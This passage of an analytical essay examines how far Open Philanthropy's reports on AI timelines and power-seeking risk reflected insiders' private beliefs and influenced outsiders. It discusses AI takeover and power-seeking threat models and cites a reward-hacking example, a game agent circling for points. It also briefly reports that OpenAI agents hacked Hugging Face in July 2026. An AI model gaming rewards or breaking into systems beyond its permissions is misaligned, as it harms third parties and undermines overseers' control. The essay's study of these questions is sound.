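Karnofsky first dismissed takeover odds under 10% or over 90% in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Another commenter took him to mean a truly catastrophic takeover. Karnofsky confirmed that this had been his view for most of the period in dispute, and added that his upper limit would now be lower, perhaps around 50%.

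For some time, then, the head of the AI programme considered 10% the lowest reasonable estimate, while the best-known figure from his staff was 5%. It is unclear when he came to this view, because "not high" in his 2016 post could already have meant 10% or more. If he did change his mind after that post, he does not credit a report for it in his reply.

Karnofsky did not think his predictions had been especially good. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, and he accepted that his old timelines might fairly count as bad predictions. But he denied that bad predictions imply bad decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge against a loss without working out the probability of every future price. He recalled spending a lot of time on what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. A 10% to 50% chance of transformative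 AI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action".

He also argued that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and more money spent quickly on alignment research. Earlier in 2025, Berger had judged that the funder spent too slowly on technical safety, which suggests otherwise. On either view, the exact numbers in the reports seem to have mattered less than what the leaders thought money could accomplish.

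### Shorter timelines in private

Several replies describe people close to the funder who expected AI sooner than Cotra did. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in and overlook the risk. The commenter thought this secrecy had done much to shape what the funder believed and what it signalled.

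The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, told Yudkowsky he had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. He remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that powerful AI was five years away and many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected it in 10 to 20 years.

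Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had records from 2017, when he asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date. Eight people's medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. They had not seen one another's curves, so the cluster around 2034 did not come from copying during the exercise, although estimates from colleagues who talk every day are hardly independent.

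Ord's figures are strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford shared the long timelines, but weaker evidence about the funder's beliefs, since none of the eight is known to have decided its grants. Still, Carlsmith worked at the institute that year and Beckstead had worked there earlier, so the people planning the reports must have known that thoughtful colleagues expected AGI in the 2030s.

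Open Philanthropy also had an unpublished model of its own. Davidson's report on takeoff speeds, which implied considerably earlier dates than Cotra's, appeared two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could suspect that the funder had held it back until short timelines became respectable. Someone who had done much of the engineering for the report replied that the basic model and argument were in place by December 2021, in a spreadsheet Davidson had built. He then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking how far the results depended on his assumptions, and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release.

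The former CHAI researcher added that a large, badly run organisation could never have noticed the change in public mood, revised its strategy, polished a long report and got it past its communications staff in two months. That is a good argument against a sudden reversal, though it does not rule out that caution had slowed the work earlier. The year of checking is enough to explain the delay. Whatever the cause, during 2022 insiders could use a model with earlier dates while outsiders still had to respond to Cotra's.

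### What writing the report did to Cotra

The best evidence about a report's effect on anyone's beliefs comes from an author and predates the dispute by almost five years. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session held a few months after she released her draft, Cotra (2021) described what had moved her own timelines most.

She had not thought seriously about the question until she read Karnofsky's 2016 post. Over the next few years, he and the technical advisers introduced her to a fairly simple argument. They argued that one could estimate the computation needed to train a model the size of a human brain, and that developers would be able to afford it within a couple of decades. Anyone who thought it moderately likely that such a model could transform the world should therefore think it moderately likely that transformative AI would arrive that soon. She found the comparison with the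 brain appealing and thought that people who confidently rejected it had no strong arguments.

She became more sceptical when she began examining the argument in mid-2019. She found that the advisers believed different versions of it, with very different training requirements. She also came to think the length of each training task mattered, which moved the date later. Reviewers of an early draft then told her she was giving too little weight to short and medium-length tasks, and she returned partway to her earlier view.

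Open Philanthropy had thus paid an employee to study a belief she had largely picked up from its leader and his advisers, and the work weakened that belief. This makes it unlikely that the report was written to confirm what her employer already thought. She was still on the staff when she gave this account, which might have made her generous to her colleagues, but the account doesn't flatter them.

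Cotra was describing only her own views, but she said that a change in the median from 2050 to 2032 would affect the funder's priorities, and that staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines than hers. This suggests that her forecast had become a reference point inside the organisation, though her colleagues were trying to overturn it.

She thought most large, lasting disagreements about such forecasts come from the weight people intuitively give to different considerations, and that shifting those weights usually takes a lot of time face to face. A new fact about computer hardware or a better model of how AI revenue pays for more research is easy to adopt, she wrote. If she was right, the months of conversation around a draft probably changed her colleagues' beliefs more than the finished text did.

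#### How far should it have moved anyone?

The former CHAI researcher defended Cotra's method as a bad way of predicting AI timelines but better than any other. The researcher argued that people with only vague opinions can reasonably change them a great deal in response to even a wild, error-prone argument, because they have little else to go on. Another commenter replied that a crazy argument is poor evidence even when it is the best available. The commenter reasoned that people could invent equally crazy arguments for any date, so having one for 2050 hardly makes 2050 more likely.

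The disagreement was mainly about how crazy the argument was. Cotra's comparison with the brain assumes that the performance gap between natural and man-made designs is roughly the same across technologies. The researcher said that the written support for this assumption was an eight-page document, and that making it solid would require testing many more designs from different points in history. Karnofsky had held his opinion for years and discussed it with the same advisers, so he had less reason to change his mind than a newcomer, and he said he did not change it much.

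### Did the reports show outsiders a milder view?

Luke Muehlhauser is the clearest case of an insider who was more worried than the reports. He had run the Singularity Institute and later led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy. He has written that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments has been that superintelligence, if anyone builds it under conditions close to today's, will probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He cannot have got that view from a report for Open Philanthropy, and he still held it after Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

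Muehlhauser distinguishes this "inside view" from the estimate he reaches after giving weight to historical comparisons and to people who disagree with him. He is more agnostic in the second estimate, which has not always been above 50%. He attributes his disagreement with Yudkowsky mostly to how confident anyone can be about technology nobody understands yet, not to pressure to sound respectable. His forecast also assumes that someone builds superintelligence. But even assuming that developers can build dangerous systems, Carlsmith's numbers imply a probability of only 8%, far below "probably".

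The reports, then, do seem to have estimated lower risk than several influential insiders did. The leaders' timelines don't fit this pattern. Karnofsky gave even odds of AI arriving by 2060, a later date than Cotra's median, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who departed from her forecast tended to expect AI later. The people who expected it sooner were mostly advisers and friends.

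One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wondered whether the funder had written some of its work to persuade sceptical outsiders that its AI programme was legitimate, perhaps to attract other billionaires. The handling of Cotra's report makes this doubtful, because a funder trying to attract billionaires would have wanted it read more widely. Cotra had hardly discussed the report with anyone outside effective altruism and AI safety, and she limited its circulation because some people in the field feared that it would encourage others to build powerful AI faster. The same commenter recalled that Cotra had disclosed in footnotes that advisers she respected expected AI sooner.

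There is also no sign that the authors published lower numbers than they believed. Cotra did become more sceptical through her inquiry, and Carlsmith publicly raised his estimate when he changed his mind.

The demands of publishing explain the gap between published and private estimates better than a deliberate decision to soften the numbers. An author has to defend a published number step by step to strangers, but much of insiders' worry rested on intuition, trust in particular people and conversations they could not repeat. Cotra admitted that she worried experts would think her stupid for missing something, and that this slowed her down and filled her writing with caveats. Estimates produced this way will tend to be more moderate than those people give in private.

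A reader in 2021 who took Carlsmith's figure for the funder's opinion would have underestimated how worried Karnofsky was. Still, the reports' claims were strong by the general public's standards. Karnofsky recalls that his odds felt like a large bet on fast progress, and few sizable institutions were then willing to publicly endorse a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

### How far to trust the witnesses

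Almost all of this testimony, except Cotra's, is a recollection of what people believed several years earlier. The recollections that can be checked are only roughly accurate. MacAskill remembered Ord's 2017 median as 15 years away, but it was 17 on Ord's own curve. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter who looked up the tournament's results found that the forecast was at least 5%. Neither error is large enough to overturn an argument, but a recollection that most staff were "above 5%" could easily be wrong by as much.

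One reader wished people would publish hashes of beliefs they had to keep private. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. An adviser with secret ten-year timelines could have posted a hash of the forecast in 2018 and revealed the forecast in 2025.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the respectable view has changed. In 2020, a philanthropist who predicted AI within a decade risked looking like a crank, but by late 2025 it was more embarrassing to have expected it in 2050. People who now remember being privately more worried are remembering something that reflects well on them. Karnofsky's testimony about timelines deserves extra weight because he admitted to a forecast that now looks wrong, whereas the claim that his colleagues had higher risk estimates makes them look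 better.

Nobody yet knows how large the mistake was. A forum user called titotal pointed out to Yudkowsky that neither AGI nor a catastrophe had happened, so nobody could call the old probabilities bad. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra had been forecasting a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and he still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for that. Most people's forecasts are now much earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her forecast was about twenty years too late, even though most of the assumptions critics attacked turned out to be right.

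Both sides also had reputations to protect. Open Philanthropy faced accusations of complacency, and the easiest defence for anyone who had worked with it was to say that insiders had been worried all along. Yudkowsky had argued for years that Open Philanthropy was wrong and considered it beyond repair. One commenter complained that he had never given a proper forecast, only a half-serious 2017 bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. He replied that saying "I don't know" was better than being precise and wrong.

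The people who answered were also an unrepresentative sample, because an employee who had thought 5% was about right had little to gain by saying so to Yudkowsky's readers in 2025. Suppose 20 of the funder's employees had an opinion on AI risk, and 8 of them privately thought the risk was higher than the reports' estimates. If 4 of those 8 replied to a post accusing their colleagues of complacency, and only 2 of the other 12 did, then 4 of the 6 replies would describe greater private worry, although most of the 20 employees did not share it.

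In early 2023, Open Philanthropy published the essay contest judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Because they record what staff thought at the time, they are a partial check on later recollections. The upper end supports the recollection that some staff were far more worried than Carlsmith had been in 2021. But at least one judge was no more worried than Carlsmith had been, several months after the release of ChatGPT.

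## Whether the reports won acceptance outside the funder

Worrying publicly about AI is more respectable than it was in 2020, and the reports may be part of the reason. But citations, replies and donations don't by themselves show that the reports changed outsiders' minds. A researcher can cite a report as background, a sceptic can answer it carefully and remain a sceptic, and a donor can fund AI safety work without having read it.

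### Citation and reuse

Most people outside the field who encountered the reports' ideas probably did so through Karnofsky. His 2021 blog series, "Most Important Century", combined much of Open Philanthropy's research into a single argument, as he and Berger noted in their review of that year. He discussed the series in interviews with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* and on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist group that gives careers advice. Both interviews took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, so the ideas had begun to reach a wider audience before the technology made them topical. The interviews show interest in the ideas, but they don't establish that the interviewers accepted them.

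80,000 Hours' *10 essential resources for understanding advanced AI and its risks* calls Carlsmith's power-seeking report "one of the central papers" arguing that AI could threaten humanity's existence. *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), also from 80,000 Hours, includes the report's shorter version among "the most influential ideas shaping the current debate". Both lists are good evidence of the report's standing among people who already work on AI risk, but weak evidence of its standing elsewhere.

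Researchers also used Carlsmith's argument. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, adopted his definition of power-seeking and asked how well experiments and theory supported the claims that AI systems will develop goals their makers did not intend and that such systems will seek power. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the agent went round in circles instead of finishing the race. She also thought the theoretical case for power-seeking was strong, but she knew of no convincing real-world example. Overall, she called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". All six researchers she interviewed worked on existential risk from AI, and none was a sceptic.

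*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the premises of Carlsmith's report into an online calculator. Users set a slider for each premise and can compare their result with the reviewers' answers. The project was inspired by a dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which a shared model had helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. But the reviewers' answers about AI differed so much that the paper expresses doubt that anyone could credibly base a decision on a pooled probability. The calculator's median was 9.15%, about three times the median of the reviews that Carlsmith published. Even a small group's typical view apparently depends on whose answers the analyst includes and how the analyst combines them.

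The shorter version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. This brought the argument into academic philosophy, but a book on longtermism will mostly attract readers who already take the distant future seriously.

The funder still recommends the reports. Coefficient Giving keeps Open Philanthropy's staff reading list online, which includes all five main reports and a warning that some of the content may be out of date. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with the thinking behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances. According to the copy on Granted AI, a grants website, the suggested readings began with Karnofsky's series and Cotra's 2022 essay on AI takeover. Applicants therefore had a financial reason to read these works, whether or not the arguments persuaded them.

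Redwood Research, one of the funder's largest grantees, uses the reports selectively. Its *AI Futurism Reading List* marks Davidson's report on takeoff speeds as "somewhat obsoleted" by newer work, but includes an exercise in which readers estimate the probability of scheming from the arguments in Carlsmith's report.

### What sceptics made of the argument

Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, was one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, which includes Carlsmith's chapter. He took the report seriously without accepting it, since an editor can think a chapter is worth publishing and still think it is wrong.

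Cotra has also debated Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who disagrees with her about how quickly AI will progress and change society. Their discussion appeared in April 2025, almost five years after her draft. By then she was well known for other work, so the discussion is better evidence of her reputation than of her report's.

A longer or more careful report might not have won over many sceptics. The makers of the online calculator say people often find no specific flaw in a prediction about AI risk but still distrust it, because they think abstract arguments with many steps often go wrong in unexpected ways. One of Hadshar's interviewees, who works on AI risk, had heard a similar objection from "really smart people", who said that accepting arguments of this kind would mean having to believe many other people's strange claims too. The interviewee agreed that the evidence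 was weaker than what people normally use to judge expensive policies.

Carlsmith could answer an objection to his third premise by adding detail, but not this one, because these sceptics doubt a whole class of arguments. They would probably need to see some predictions from such arguments come true.

### Other donors

The FTX Future Fund, a donor outside Open Philanthropy, came close to naming the reports as reasons for its giving. When Beckstead and colleagues announced the fund's 2022 prize, they recommended Carlsmith's power-seeking report and Karnofsky's series to readers who wanted to know more about the dangers. They also said that both works and Cotra's forecast would have qualified for a $200,000 award for the standard reference on a question.

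On two points, the reports supported beliefs Beckstead already held. He had thought "for a long time" that computers would eventually be able to do what brains do, and cited Carlsmith's brain study as a good reference for that view. He had also long believed that a reasonable starting estimate gives AGI a significant chance of arriving within 20 years, and considered Davidson's version of the argument the best. Carlsmith's premises about AI danger may have affected him more. He said he would probably change his estimate of the danger if someone convinced him that the probabilities of those premises should be much higher or lower.

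Many more donors have since become interested in AI risk. The call for proposals mentions more than 20 philanthropists, besides Good Ventures, who had told Coefficient Giving they were concerned about catastrophic harm from AI. Berger says the money the organisation directed from outside donors more than doubled in 2025, though that total covers every cause. A recruitment post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, refers to dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. None of these figures shows what persuaded the donors.

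Much of the new money may come from people who have watched AI progress from inside the industry. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. People who build these systems hardly need Cotra's report to learn that AI might soon be powerful. Two of Anthropic's founders, Amodei and Olah, also helped form the funder's views. If either cited one of the reports as a reason for giving, he would partly be citing his own earlier arguments.

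### Can a precise figure lend false authority?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should give no weight to numbers like Carlsmith's. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to human extinction caused by AI has ever happened. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a good theory and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions around it will develop. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

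Narayanan and Kapoor do not name any of Open Philanthropy's reports, but their criticism applies to those reports. Cotra's forecast depended on a comparison with the brain's computing power, and they consider such comparisons far shakier than the assumptions behind estimates of asteroid risk. Carlsmith explained his reasoning at length, but each of his six probabilities was still a judgement.

A forecaster's record is also weak evidence that her estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If a disaster's real probability is one in a million, her forecast is 10,000 times too high, but rare disasters come up so seldom that her overall score barely suffers. A judge would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under one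 common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, to be 95% sure which forecaster is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what happens when officials use the numbers. They argue that when experts express vague fears as percentages, policymakers end up with the same vague fears, which now seem more scientific. They also think a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, to the people affected. They don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts, so they do not condemn Open Philanthropy for using Carlsmith's estimate to choose grants. But private and public use are hard to separate in this case, because Coefficient Giving's governance team, which tries to shape AI laws and policies, gave more than $140 million in 2025, according to the organization's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*.

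Carlsmith had anticipated much of this in the caveats to his estimate, which he meant mainly to help locate disagreements. Some readers used the report as he intended. Hadshar examined the evidence for parts of the argument without relying on Carlsmith's 5% estimate, and the calculator let users replace all six of his probabilities with their own.

However, people sometimes repeated Carlsmith's 5% figure without his caveats. Yudkowsky was still attacking it as Open Philanthropy's view in 2025, more than three years after Carlsmith had abandoned it. A single number is much easier to remember than the warnings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that officials should not treat such a figure as a measurement. Their case against publishing it with the reasoning is weaker, and they themselves ask forecasters to explain their methods rather than stop publishing.

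One reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two should not be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that those who want to restrict other people's freedom have the greater burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it does not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

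Another commenter raised a problem with interpreting any single probability of disaster. If people were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. Carlsmith's estimate has the same problem, because his fourth and fifth premises depend partly on how people respond to dangerous AI. If the risk were 20% without precautions and 5% with the precautions he expects, a government that relaxed because of the 5% figure could push the risk back towards 20%.

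### AI progress and public warnings

Concern about AI risk spread rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That May, hundreds of experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Carlsmith's report had been public for two years by then and Cotra's for almost three. If the reports had been the main cause, concern should have begun to spread widely in 2021 or early 2022.

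The funder's own account also attributes the wider agreement among experts to the technology and the scientists, without crediting its reports. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen pointed to AI companies' admissions that they did not know how to control their systems reliably, and to warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also mentioned that three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had turned to safety work.

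Foundations usually like to take credit for their successes, so the omission of the reports suggests that Berger and Oehlsen did not think the reports were a major cause. But they also had a reason to leave the reports out, because independent scientists are more convincing than a funder's own employees. Their account explains why experts agree more than they used to, but it does not cover what those experts had read.

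The experience of George Rosenfeld, who helps lead the funder's work on catastrophic risks, fits the same explanation. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026) told his friends and family that he had long been sceptical but changed his mind because AI kept progressing faster than he predicted. To persuade them, he cited the length of software task that AI can complete, which had been doubling every few months, and Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had grown from $100 million to $9 billion in two years. He also quoted Cotra's latest forecasts, noting that she had recently placed third among 413 people forecasting AI developments. He recommended Karnofsky's series, but none of the long reports was on his reading list.

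Events can also reach people who would never read a report. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, over several days. Smith's interview with Berger opens with that incident. Berger had been somewhat sceptical of the AI work when he joined, but he told Smith that recent AI progress had made the early grants look "quite prescient".

Both explanations may be partly right. ChatGPT could have made people look for an account of what might go wrong, and Carlsmith's report was an existing one that people could critique. In that case the reports would have influenced how people understood the risk more than how many worried about it. Hadshar's review is consistent with this, since she cited the May 2023 statement as a sign of growing concern and then used Carlsmith's definition to examine the risk.

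Surveys of the same people in 2020, 2022 and 2024, with the same questions each time, could help separate the effect of the reports from that of ChatGPT. If concern rose before ChatGPT's release among people who had read the reports, with no similar rise among colleagues who had not, that would suggest the reports had an effect. Comparing fears that the reports covered with fears they did not would also help. For example, if the share of researchers worried about an AI takeover rose from 20% to 40%, and the share worried about AI-designed bioweapons, which none of the main reports examined, rose from 20% to 38%, something other than the reports would probably explain most of both increases.

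Coefficient Giving could learn about donors more directly by asking the 20 or more who contacted it what first made them take AI risk seriously, without suggesting any answers. Researchers could also have some sceptics read Carlsmith's shorter report and others watch a current AI agent at work, then survey both groups several months later.
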